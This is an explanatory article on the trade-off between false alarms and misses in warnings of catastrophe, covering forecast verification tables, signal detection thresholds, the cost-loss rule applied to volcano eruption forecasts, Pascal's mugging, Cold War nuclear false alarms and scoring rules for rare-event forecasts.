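# Weighing false alarms against misses when warning about catastrophic technologies

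## What counts as a false alarm, and what counts as a miss?

A false alarm is a warning of a disaster that was not coming, and a miss is a disaster that came without a warning. Waiting for stronger evidence before giving a warning leads to fewer false alarms but more misses. Weather forecasters, doctors and intelligence analysts have worked on this trade-off for decades. It also arises with dangerous technologies, where a single miss could be ruinous. Many false alarms may then be worth accepting, although each does some harm and may make people less likely to heed the next warning.

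The usual reference point is Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. A shepherd boy repeatedly tricks the villagers into running to save his flock. When a real wolf appears, they assume he is tricking them again, and the wolf eats the sheep. The moral of the Greek version is that nobody believes a liar, even one who is telling the truth. People now also say that someone "cried wolf" when an honest warning came to nothing, which gives the person who warned some of the boy's bad reputation. The idiom also leaves out that the boy's last warning was correct and that the flock died because nobody responded to it.

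### Rates and ratios

Forecasters sort their record in a two-by-two table, by whether they warned and whether the event happened. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) describes the version behind the US National Weather Service's performance figures, whose four cells are called hit, miss, false alarm and all clear. The last cry of the boy who cried wolf counts as a hit, because the table records whether a warning preceded the event, not how people responded.

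An invented example from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, covers a year of daily rain forecasts:

| | Rain | No rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of rain | 82 hits | 38 false alarms | 120 |
| No forecast of rain | 23 misses | 222 all clears | 245 |
| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

The hit rate is the share of rainy days that the forecasters predicted (82 of 105, or 78%). The false alarm rate is the share of dry days for which they predicted rain (38 of 260, or 15%). The false alarm ratio is the share of their rain forecasts that were wrong (38 of 120, or 32%).

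Even specialists mix up the false alarm rate and the false alarm ratio. Both divide the same 38 days, the rate by the number of dry days and the ratio by the number of rain forecasts. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007), in *False alarms and close calls*, defined the "false alarm rate" as the fraction of forecast events that did not occur, which is the ratio. They corrected the mistake in *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), where they also reported that 10 of 26 articles using the terms in American Meteorological Society journals between 2001 and 2007 had departed from the accepted definitions.

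Confusing the share of warnings that are wrong with the share of safe cases that are flagged is most misleading when the danger is rare. Suppose that 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a warner flags 90% of the dangerous cases and 5% of the safe ones. Among 100,000 cases, 100 are dangerous, and the warner flags 90 of them. The other 99,900 are safe, and the warner flags 4,995 of those. Only 90 of the 5,085 warnings are right, so there are about 55 false alarms for each hit. A critic who says that 98% of the warnings were wrong and an admirer who says that the warner misjudged only 5% of the safe cases are therefore both telling the truth.

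The share of warnings that are right is bH / (bH + (1 − b)F), where b is the base rate (how often the danger occurs among comparable cases), H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate. If the base rate rises to 1 in 10, a warner with the same hit and false alarm rates as before is right two times in three. The false alarm ratio therefore depends on the base rate as well as the warner's skill, and a high ratio does not by itself show poor judgement.

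Counting correct answers is no better a guide. Someone who never warned would miss all 100 dangers but still be right in 99.9% of the 100,000 cases, compared with 95% for the warner above. CAWCR makes the same point about rare weather, where accuracy depends mainly on getting the most common outcome right, usually "no event".

### Discrimination and threshold

A hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% reflect both discrimination, which is how well the warner can tell dangerous cases from safe ones, and the threshold, which is how much evidence the warner demands before speaking. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate the difference with two overlapping curves for glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to go with high pressure in the eye. On their made-up scale, healthy eyes show pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from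 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. The doctor picks a cutpoint, say 30, and treats every reading at or above it as a sign of disease.

The hit rate is the area under the diseased curve to the right of the cutpoint, and the false alarm rate is the area under the healthy curve to the right of it. Both rates rise when the cutpoint moves left and fall when it moves right. As long as the curves stay where they are, moving the cutpoint to reduce false alarms therefore adds misses.

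Swets and colleagues illustrate this with numbers for breast cancer screening. A radiologist who acts whenever the probability of cancer reaches 5% might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% might raise those figures to 95 and 50. But far more women are healthy than have cancer, so the increase in false alarms applies to a much larger group. If one woman in 100 had cancer, then among 10,000 women the lower threshold would find 15 more cancers and wrongly flag 2,970 more healthy women, about 200 for each extra cancer found. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

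A low threshold can look like poor discrimination. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares two imaginary people who try to recognise faces they have seen before. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% and wrongly claims 50%. Average accuracy across old and new faces is 84% for the first person and 74% for the second, which makes the second person's memory seem worse. But if the evidence for old and new faces follows two bell curves of equal width, the curves are about two standard deviations apart for both people, so their memories are equally good and they differ only in how readily they say yes.

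Reducing both false alarms and misses requires better evidence, or a better way of combining it, to move the curves apart. Swets and colleagues favour statistical rules that weigh many clues at once, such as a patient's age and the features of an X-ray. When the evidence and the method stay the same, critics who ask for fewer false alarms are in effect asking for more misses.

### Why a warning goes unfulfilled

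A rain forecast is a false alarm if no rain falls, because nobody can stop the rain. People can prevent many other dangers, so a more neutral term is useful for warnings about them. An unfulfilled warning is any warning that is not followed by the disaster it warned of, whatever the reason.

A warning can be a false alarm because the warner misjudged the risk. In 1977 the US required a label on products containing the sweetener saccharin because regulators believed it caused cancer in humans. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* classes that decision as a genuine error, based on later evidence.

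But a warner may also have been right to give a low probability. Someone who correctly announces a 10% chance of disaster on ten separate occasions should expect about nine to pass without one. Those nine warnings are false alarms in the sense that no disaster was coming, but the warner made no mistake in giving them. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, compares such a warning to fire insurance, which a homeowner can be right to buy even if the house never burns down. An onlooker usually cannot tell from a single quiet outcome whether the warner judged the odds correctly or misread the evidence.

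The remaining possibility is that people responded and averted the disaster. Such a warning was not a false alarm, though it looks like one afterwards. Y2K, the fear that computers would fail at the turn of the year 2000, is the standard disputed case. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought it unjust to mock alarmists because things had turned out less badly than they said. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*. Davis (2003), in *Strategic Warning*, a paper for the CIA's centre for the study of intelligence analysis, likewise holds that the main goal of warning is to limit damage, and that predictive accuracy comes second. By that standard, an analyst whose warning leads officials to stop an attack has succeeded, even though the forecast will look wrong.

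Jonas's defence is too broad if anyone can invoke it, because a warner whose prediction failed can always say that the response prevented the disaster. So the claim needs evidence that the danger was real and that the response was large enough to remove it.

Members of the public disagree about which of these cases "false alarm" covers. Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 people in US counties that had recently had a tornado or a tornado warning and asked them what a false alarm is. About 41% described a reasonable warning that did not come true, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning without just cause, and some of them spoke of being lied to. Only 11% of the sampled households responded, so the percentages are rough. Even so, when a forecaster admits to a false alarm, many people will think the forecaster is admitting to a blunder or a lie.

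### Why technologies are harder to judge than storms

A tornado warning covers a specific area and period. If no tornado touches down there in that time, the National Weather Service counts a false alarm. After a few seasons it has enough cases to compute a false alarm ratio, which Trainor and colleagues put at 74% for the five years before their study. Technological catastrophes don't provide enough cases for this kind of calculation. Where a feared disaster has never happened, the hit rate is zero divided by zero. The false alarm rate is also hard to compute, because it requires a count of safe occasions, and nobody has settled whether an occasion is a year, a product or a whole line of research.

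A warning without a deadline is also hard to count as a false alarm. Someone who warns that a technology will one day cause a disaster can always answer that the time has not yet come. Even when the claim is fixed, the evidence may take decades to arrive. Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics had accused regulators or campaigners of raising the alarm over nothing, most of them about chemicals, foods, medicines and technologies. In about a third, the risk turned out to be real. In another third, the science remained unsettled. For mobile phones, for instance, most reviews found no harm from less than ten years of use and too little evidence about longer use. Only four of the 88 cases met the definition of a regulatory false positive.

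That figure of four is too low as a count of false alarms in general. Hansen and Tickner counted a case only if a government had acted on the fear and scientists later had at least "high confidence" that the original risk was absent. This excludes the scare over autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, because no authority restricted the vaccine. Yet the scare was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, since many parents refused the vaccine and large studies found no link. The unsettled third of the cases is better evidence of how hard it is to judge a warning about technology, even after years of research.

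Vagueness makes misses hard to identify too. According to Davis, US intelligence told officials clearly and often before the attacks of 11 September 2001 that a major al-Qa'ida attack inside the country was increasingly likely, and many officials believed it. But nobody warned of the specific plot. This was a miss if a warning has to identify the incident, but a hit that led to too little action if warning of the general danger is enough.

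Events that almost happened are hard to classify in a yes-or-no table. Barnes and colleagues object that the official scoring of weather warnings gives forecasters no credit for close calls, so a warning counts against them as much when a tornado occurs just outside the warned area as when the sky stays clear. Mackie defines a near miss as an event that came without a warning and could have done harm but did not. If the table counts only harmful events, a near miss is recorded as an all clear, and the failure to warn isn't penalized.

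Giving credit for being almost right is risky because people claim it selectively. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that professional observers of world politics tended to reject claims that history had nearly gone another way when those claims undermined their preferred account of the past, and to accept such claims when they could use them to say they had been almost right. How close the world came to a war or a laboratory disaster is largely a matter of argument, unlike a tornado's distance from the edge of a warned area, which can be measured.

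Finally, a warning can change the risk it describes, because people act on it. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay on the blog unfoldingatlas, argues that a forecast of high risk can prompt precautions that make it too high, while a forecast of low risk can lead to neglect that makes it too low. It proposes stating the risk separately for each response society might make. A reader replies in a comment that a single accurate forecast usually still exists, provided the real risk varies smoothly with the stated one. Suppose the chance of disaster is 60% if the forecaster puts it at zero, and every ten percentage points of stated risk prompt enough precaution to lower the real risk by five points. A forecast of 60% then produces a real risk of 30%, and a forecast of 20% produces one of 50%, but a forecast of 40% produces exactly 40%. Even when the forecast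 is accurate, if no disaster happens, onlookers cannot tell whether the precautions prevented one or none was coming.

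## How likely must a catastrophe be before a warning is worth giving?

A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance that the harm is coming. Meteorologists have long used this cost-loss rule to value forecasts. The threshold for acting is very low when the precaution costs little and the possible loss is large, and very high when acting on a false alarm would itself be a disaster. The rule works poorly when the possible loss has no upper limit.

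### The cost-loss rule

Let C be the cost of the precaution, L the loss it would prevent and p the probability that the disaster is coming. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Disaster coming | No disaster coming |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | C | C |
| Do nothing | L | 0 |

Taking the precaution costs C whether or not the catastrophe happens. Doing nothing leads to a loss of L with probability p, so the expected loss is pL. The precaution therefore has the lower expected cost when pL > C, or p > C/L. This threshold, C/L, is called the cost-loss ratio.

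L includes only the losses the precaution would prevent. For an evacuation, it includes the residents' lives but not their houses, which the disaster would destroy anyway. The evolutionary psychiatrist Randolph Nesse states the rule this way in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), comparing the cost of a precaution with the reduction in expected harm. If a precaution that costs 1 would only halve a loss of 100, L is 50 and the threshold is 2% rather than 1%.

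On her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, Katja Grace, who writes about risks from AI, applied this reasoning to the boy who cried wolf. If losing the flock is 100 times as bad as answering a call for nothing, the threshold is 1%. Out of 100 calls at that probability, on average one is real and 99 are false alarms. Answering them all takes 100 runs and prevents a loss as bad as 100 runs, so the villagers break even. Grace therefore says it is worth "up to ninety-nine false alarms" to stop the attack.

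A sensible warner who speaks up whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1% should average well under 99 false alarms per hit, because some warnings will be given at 5%, 30% or 90%, and a larger share of those will come true. If a long record shows 99 or more false alarms for every hit, the warner has probably been speaking up on evidence that was too weak.

Strictly speaking, this is a rule for responding to danger rather than for warning about it. A warning takes little effort to give, but it prevents nothing unless someone acts on it. The downside to weigh is therefore mostly the burden of the response, plus any credibility the warner loses if the alarm is false.

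One reader objected to Grace's argument because the shepherd is not the only one who has to run. His ratio may be 1 to 100 while his neighbours' is only about 1 to 10. He might then think a twentieth false alarm was worth giving when they did not think it was worth answering. Nobody would then come for the twenty-first call, even if there was a wolf.

The objection is right that people with different ratios need different thresholds, but the number of false alarms alone doesn't show whether the calls are worth answering. Neighbours with a ratio of 1 to 10 gain by answering any call with more than a 10% chance of being real. If twenty false alarms come with three real wolves, answering every call is worthwhile, because 23 runs prevent harm equivalent to 30 runs. If they come with only one, it isn't, because 21 runs prevent harm equivalent to 10.

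The best threshold for the village depends on everyone's combined losses, both from answering calls and from attacks. Suppose that the shepherd and nine neighbours each lose 1 by answering a call, that all ten are needed to stop an attack, and that the shepherd would lose 100 in an attack and each neighbour 10. Responding then means a total loss of 10 but prevents a loss of 190, so it is worthwhile for the village when the chance of an attack is above about 5%. If they each considered only their own losses, the shepherd would call at 1% and the neighbours would stay at home below 10%.

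At a probability of 7%, the shepherd expects to be 6 better off if the neighbours come, and they expect to be only 2.7 worse off between them, so he could pay them to come and everyone would gain. At 3%, he would gain 2 and they would lose 6.3, so his gain would not cover their loss and the call is not worth answering. Neither the shepherd's private ratio nor the neighbours' is therefore the right one to use. He could also avoid some of the conflict by saying how likely a wolf is, because neighbours who hear "perhaps 3%" can stay at home and still come when he says 30%.

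### The smoke detector principle

Nesse, in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, uses the cost-loss rule to explain why the human body also produces so many false alarms, such as pain, vomiting and panic when there is no real danger. In one example, an impala hears a noise that could be a lion or something harmless. Nesse supposes that running away uses 300 kilocalories, and that failing to run from a predator does harm equivalent to losing 300,000. The impala should then run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 1,000. For noises right at that threshold, it will run unnecessarily 999 times for every time it escapes a real predator.

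The same model shows that the strength of evidence the impala needs before running depends on how common predators are. If predators make 1 in 10,000 of the noises an impala hears, it needs evidence that is about ten times as likely if a predator made the noise as if something harmless did. That raises the chance of a predator to about 1 in 1,000, which is the threshold for running. So when the danger is rare, even a warner who needs only a 1 in 1,000 chance should ask for some evidence.

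*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) compares the body's false alarms to those of a smoke detector, which people put up with because the alternative is to risk burning to death. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, Nesse recalls that he could not at first believe his own calculations, which also have a practical use in medicine. Most of the body's alarm responses are unnecessary on any given occasion, so doctors can usually block them safely and relieve a lot of suffering. But occasionally the response is needed, as when codeine suppresses a cough and the patient gets pneumonia. Someone who ignored alarms could likewise go a long time without coming to harm and wrongly conclude that the alarms were useless.

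Nesse's calorie figures are illustrative, and he assumes that natural selection has brought the body's thresholds close to the best ones. Selection acted through a vast number of animals and encounters. A government considering a new technology has no such history of trial and error, so it has to estimate both the probability of a catastrophe and the loss it would cause.

### A test on five volcanoes

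Some volcanoes erupt often enough for researchers to test the rule on real records. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues did this for five volcanoes in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (*Nature Communications*, August 2026). They used a machine-learning model that takes the past 96 hours of seismic data and produces a number between 0 and 1, where a higher number means an eruption in the next 48 hours is more likely. They ran the model on past data, counted an alarm whenever the number crossed a threshold, and compared the alarms with the eruptions that followed.

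They scored each threshold by its potential economic value, or PEV:

PEV = 1 − (Cb + Lm) / L

Here C is the cost of one false alarm, b is the number of false alarms, L is the loss if nobody acts on any forecast, and m is the share of eruptions the model misses. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than none scores 0. A negative score means the false alarms and misses together cost more than having no forecast. If false alarms cost USD 5 million in total, L were USD 20 million, and the model missed a quarter of the eruptions, the PEV would be 0.5. The formula leaves out the cost of precautions before real eruptions, but this matters little when L is many times C.

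The researchers had to assume most of the costs. They used records of recent deadly eruptions for Whakaari and Ontake, but relied more on hypothetical disasters for the other volcanoes.

| Volcano | Main precaution | Cost of a false alarm (USD) | Loss from a missed eruption (USD) | Losses avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whakaari, New Zealand | Stop tourist visits | 0.5 million | 20 million, for one miss in five | 36% |
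| Ontake, Japan | Close summit trails | 1 million a day | 400 million | 90% |
| Ruapehu, New Zealand | Close ski fields | 0.5 million a day | 75 million | 46% |
| Copahue, Chile and Argentina | Evacuate nearby communities | 0.5 million a day | 30 million | 40% |
| Bezymianny, Russia | Reroute flights | 1 million a day | 250 million | 35–38% |

At Whakaari, where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, the 36% saving came from a threshold of 0.60. The researchers treated only one missed eruption in five as catastrophic, because an eruption may come when nobody is on the island. Costs rose in small steps with forecasts, as false alarms accumulated, whereas without forecasts they stayed flat and then jumped. Between jumps, using forecasts was sometimes more expensive, so a low threshold pays off only over a long period, and the accounts for a quiet year would show only the cost of false alarms.

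The Ontake result looks the most impressive, but it comes from a test with only one eruption. The model avoided 90% of the losses despite 40 false alarms. At USD 1 million each, those alarms cost USD 40 million, a tenth of the USD 400 million that the researchers assigned to the 2014 eruption, which killed 63 people. If the model had missed that eruption, the total would have been USD 440 million, 10% more than with no forecasts. The result shows how many false alarms one hit can offset, but it is weak evidence of how reliably the model would catch the next eruption.

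The dollar savings are harder to interpret than the percentages. Ardid and colleagues report that the best threshold at Whakaari would have saved up to about USD 220 million, but five eruptions at USD 20 million each add up to only USD 100 million, so they must have assumed larger losses. Their methods section also gives the cost of a false alarm there as 0.5 million New Zealand dollars a day, not 0.5 million US dollars per alarm, which matters if an alarm lasts several days.

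The best threshold at Whakaari was a model output of about 0.85 to 0.90. This can be consistent with the cost-loss rule because the output, which Ardid and colleagues call a "likelihood proxy", can't be read directly as a probability. If one missed eruption in five costs USD 20 million, the average miss costs USD 4 million. With false alarms at USD 0.5 million, acting is worthwhile once the probability of an eruption reaches about 12.5%. If eruptions followed about one in eight readings of 0.89, acting at that reading would mean acting at a probability of 12.5%.

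The best threshold for a warning depends on the scale a model uses. In a comparison of models on the same five eruptions at Whakaari, the best threshold was 0.89 for a model built for that volcano, 0.62 for one trained on many volcanoes, and 94 for a simple measure of ground shaking, which uses a different scale. Before applying the cost-loss ratio to a model's output, someone has to check how often eruptions follow each reading. Human experts' estimates need the same check, because events that an expert calls 80% likely may happen only a third of the time.

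The researchers could also find the best threshold after seeing the eruptions, which no official can do. They suggest that volcano observatories start with a threshold of about 0.65 to 0.70, which gave positive value under a wide range of assumed costs, and adjust it as evidence comes in. Each model had only five or six eruptions to go on at the three volcanoes where they compared models, so the next eruption could easily change the best threshold.

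A test on past data also cannot show whether people would have obeyed. Ardid and colleagues assume that every alarm leads to an evacuation and that evacuation removes all danger to life. At Whakaari, tour operators would have paid for most of the false alarms, while visitors and guides would have gained most of the safety. The neighbours objection applies here too, and the researchers note that operators may lobby against closures. With a threshold of 0.7, a rule that kept each alarm active until the readings had stayed low for five days would have put the island under warning for 118 of 1,645 days between 2015 and 2020, or only 7% of the time. Operators might still have rejected the rule, even if it would have saved money overall.

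### When the loss has no upper limit

As the possible loss grows, the cost-loss ratio shrinks towards zero. If there is no limit to how bad a disaster can be, a bad enough one justifies any precaution, however unlikely the disaster is. Nesse calls his principle "a biological version of Pascal's Wager", after Blaise Pascal's argument that the chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God.

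The problem arises even with finite stakes. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger claims to have magic powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, and the money in the wallet is worth only one, so Pascal hands it over. If Pascal had named a smaller probability, the mugger could have offered more days. In the same way, someone warning of a catastrophe could defend almost any demand by describing a bigger one.

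Pascal pays the mugger partly because he values every extra happy day as much as the last, without limit. If there were a ceiling on how much any outcome could matter, the mugger couldn't always persuade him by promising more. But close to that ceiling, another billion deaths would make a disaster count as hardly any worse, which many people would find hard to accept.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a "leverage penalty", under which a claim is judged less probable the more people's fates it would make depend on one person's choice. According to Wikipedia's article *Pascal's mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem, replied that the penalty could rule out such claims even when they are probable enough to take seriously. An engineer who finds a fault in a dam above a large city should not lose credibility because so many people live there.

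Another option is to refuse to give in to threats. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that a firm policy of ignoring blackmail works against a mugger who threatens to hurt people, but not against Bostrom's mugger, who offers a reward. The policy does not help with most warnings either, because refusing to bargain has no effect on an asteroid or a virus.

The tiny probabilities may also cancel out. For all Pascal knows, some other stranger with magic powers will reward him for keeping his wallet. A precaution against one imaginary catastrophe might likewise cause another of the same size. The probabilities cancel only when there is no reason to think one possibility is more likely than the other, and evidence such as a measured infection rate or a known fault in a reactor provides such a reason.

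Most serious warnings do not depend on probabilities as tiny as those in Pascal's mugging. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares working on large risks to voting, which few people regard as a mugging even though a single vote is very unlikely to decide an election. But the line between a reasonable warning and a mugging is not sharp. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks only for a pint of beer, and he relies on plausible claims about humanity's long future and the minute chance that an everyday act could affect it, rather than on magic.

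None of these replies gives a precise probability below which a warning can be ignored. A more practical test is whether anyone can estimate the probability well enough for the calculation to be useful. Suppose a loss is a billion times the cost of preventing it. At a probability of 1 in 10 million, the precaution is worth 100 times its cost, and at 1 in 10 billion it is worth a tenth of its cost. If nobody can tell those two probabilities apart, nobody can use the rule to decide what to do. The rule still works for a risk of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 that is based on a known mechanism or a record of similar cases, even if the loss is enormous. A commenter on worldspiritsockpuppet complains about people who make the opposite mistake to Pascal's by refusing to act against a catastrophe until they are more than 99.9% sure it will happen.

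### When the false alarm is the catastrophe

The simple rule p > C/L assumes that the response does the same harm whether or not the danger is real. That assumption fails when a country would answer a warning of nuclear attack by launching its own missiles, because if the warning is false, the launch starts a nuclear war. Let F be the harm done by acting on a false alarm, and B the net benefit of acting on a real one. Acting is then worthwhile only if pB > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(F + B). If F is 99 times B, the threshold is 99%.

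On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software that simulated an attack had somehow got into the live warning system, and NORAD could not later reproduce the fault. The US launched ten fighter planes, and the president's airborne command post for nuclear war took off without him. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, adds that bomber crews went to their planes and that staff at US radar sites, when asked, reported no missiles. NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

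An aide once woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to tell him that Soviet missiles were on their way. In a second call, the aide said there were 2,200 of them. Brzezinski was about a minute from phoning Carter when the aide called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, when a faulty computer chip set off another false alarm.

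The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983. Its satellites reported five missile launches from the US, and the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest", according to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). Petrov, the duty officer, told headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he says he was far from certain, but ground radar had not confirmed a launch and he trusted it more than the satellites. Investigators later found that the satellite system had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as missiles.

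A 50% chance of an eruption would be more than enough reason to evacuate the area around a volcano. A 50% chance that a nuclear attack is under way would justify a counterstrike only if striking a real attacker did more good than striking an innocent country did harm. It is hard to see how retaliation could do that much good, since it would not save the cities under attack.

Petrov's decision may have mattered less than the popular story suggests. The BBC's article describes Soviet retaliation as almost certain if he had reported an attack. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, argues that a catastrophe was "extremely unlikely". The alarm seems to have gone up the chain of command automatically, whatever Petrov did. Even if the leaders had believed it, they would at most have issued a preliminary command making a launch possible, and would normally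 have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering one. Podvig's account is more convincing because it explains each step of the procedure, though he admits that few Soviet documents on such incidents are available.

Both countries in effect used several thresholds. The US scrambled fighters on a weak, unconfirmed signal because it could call them back, and the Soviet preliminary command also left time to reconsider. Only a launch was irreversible, and the Soviet procedure required near certainty before launching. The same approach makes sense for other warnings that could prompt a drastic response, such as the mistaken US estimate of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion, because evidence strong enough to justify inspections may be far too weak to justify a war.

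Even the reversible steps carried some risk. After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, setting off a chain reaction. One official could only say he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

Wright argues that the US should give up the option of launching on warning because it gains so little from it. When he wrote in 2015, a surprise attack could at worst have destroyed 450 land-based missiles in their silos. Submarines would still have carried about 1,050 warheads, enough to deter an attacker. Officials replied that a president should have every option available, and that putting missiles back on alert in a crisis could make the crisis worse. Wright answered that there would be no reason to put them back on alert if war plans no longer included launching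 on warning.

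## How can warnings of rare catastrophes be scored?

Researchers can score probability forecasts by comparing them with what happened. The usual scores are designed so that forecasters do best by saying what they believe. When disasters are rare, though, it can take a very long record to tell a careful forecaster from a complacent one. Judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened rewards people who exaggerate the risk.

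Forecasts are much easier to score if they are numbers. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but they told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance". According to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019), the person who wrote the chiefs' report meant "not too good", while Kennedy allegedly took the phrase more hopefully.

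Reviewers can sometimes turn a verbal forecast into a probability. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) describes how five reviewers read a US intelligence estimate which said outside actors were "not likely" to be a major driver of violence in Iraq. They put the probability that this forecast would hold at between 70% and 85%, close enough for the average to be a fair reading of the statement. Widely different figures would have shown that the statement meant very little.

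### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In an example from Mellers and colleagues, a forecaster gives a 40% chance that Bashar al-Assad will lose power in Syria by the end of 2016. He stayed in power, so the score is 0.4², or 0.16. If he had lost power, it would have been 0.6², or 0.36. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions. Some tournaments add the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question but leaves the ranking unchanged.

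The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so again lower is better. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it 5% scores 3.0, one who gave it 1% scores 4.6 and one who gave it 0.1% scores 6.9. The penalty has no upper limit, and a forecaster who said 0% scores infinity.

The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting website, warns users that moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves their score by only 0.009 if the forecast is right but worsens it by 2.3 if it is wrong. The same figures apply to lowering the estimated chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.1%.

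Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters expect to do best by stating what they believe. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, call a score strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. For the Brier score, suppose someone believes the probability is p but states q. The expected score is then

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster has no control over the first term, and the second is smallest when q equals p.

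Some sensible-looking scores fail this test. One is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. Lower is better, and someone who believed the risk was 5% would expect a score of 0.095 for saying so and 0.05 for saying 0%, so this score would reward people for denying small risks.

### Twenty possible disasters

In a hypothetical set of 20 similar occasions, one ends in disaster. A precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100. Following the cost-loss rule, officials take it whenever the forecast probability of disaster is above 1%.

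| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Total cost of following the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.05 | Infinite | 100 |
| Always 0.1% | 0.0499 | 0.35 | 100 |
| Always 5% | 0.0475 | 0.20 | 20 |
| Always 100% | 0.95 | Infinite | 20 |
| 50% on two occasions, including the disaster, and 0% on the rest | 0.025 | 0.07 | 2 |

The forecaster who always says 5% gets a barely better Brier score than the one who always says 0%. Yet officials who act on the 5% forecasts pay for 20 precautions, while those who trust the 0% forecasts suffer a loss of 100. The difference between the two forecasters is much larger on the logarithmic score.

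Cost alone is no better as a measure, because officials pay 20 whether they follow a forecaster who always predicts disaster or one who says 5%. The two forecasters' Brier scores do differ, at 0.95 and 0.0475 respectively. A fair assessment therefore needs both a measure of accuracy and an estimate of what people would lose by acting on the forecasts.

The forecaster who always says 5% has perfect calibration, since 5% of the occasions end in disaster, but no discrimination, because the forecast never changes. The last forecaster in the table has both. Singling out two suspicious occasions roughly halves the Brier score and cuts the cost by nine-tenths.

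Merkle and Steyvers explain the differences between proper scores in terms of people's decisions. Someone with a cost-loss ratio of c acts whenever the forecast is above c. If the loss is 1, a needless precaution wastes c, and failing to act before a disaster costs 1 − c more than acting would have. A proper score for yes-or-no questions adds up these costs over people with different ratios, and scores differ in how much weight they give each ratio.

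The Brier score gives equal weight to every ratio of precaution cost to potential loss between 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0% and 5% lead to different actions only for people whose ratio is below 5%, a small part of that range, so the two Brier scores are close. The logarithmic score weights each ratio c by 1/(c(1 − c)), which is about 101 at a ratio of 1% and 4 at 50%. People who can guard against a possible catastrophe for 1% of the loss therefore count about 25 times as much as people whose precaution costs half the loss.

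The choice of scoring rule can change who looks like a good forecaster. Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had all answered the same 21 questions about world events, and found a correlation of only 0.15 between the Brier and logarithmic rankings, where 1 would mean the same order. The person who ranked third on the Brier score ranked last on the logarithmic score because of some extreme forecasts that were wrong. Ten people are too few to show how often this happens, but a judge who picks the score after seeing the results could use that choice to favor a particular forecaster.

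The logarithmic score is better suited to catastrophes because anyone who forecasts 0% has declared the disaster impossible, and the score penalizes that forecast infinitely if the disaster happens. Its drawback is that one such mistake permanently ruins a forecaster's record, however good the rest of it is. A judge could set a minimum forecast, such as 0.01%, but the score then couldn't distinguish between risks smaller than that.

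Luck also affects any score based on a short record. If each of the 20 occasions really carried a 5% risk, there would be a 36% chance of no disaster at all. The forecaster who always said 0% would then have a perfect score on both measures and would beat the one who correctly said 5%. Rarer events require a much longer record. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of some catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.1%. Fifty years without the catastrophe are only about 1.6 times as likely if the second forecaster is right than if the first is, which is weak evidence for settling a tenfold disagreement.

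### The forecaster's dilemma

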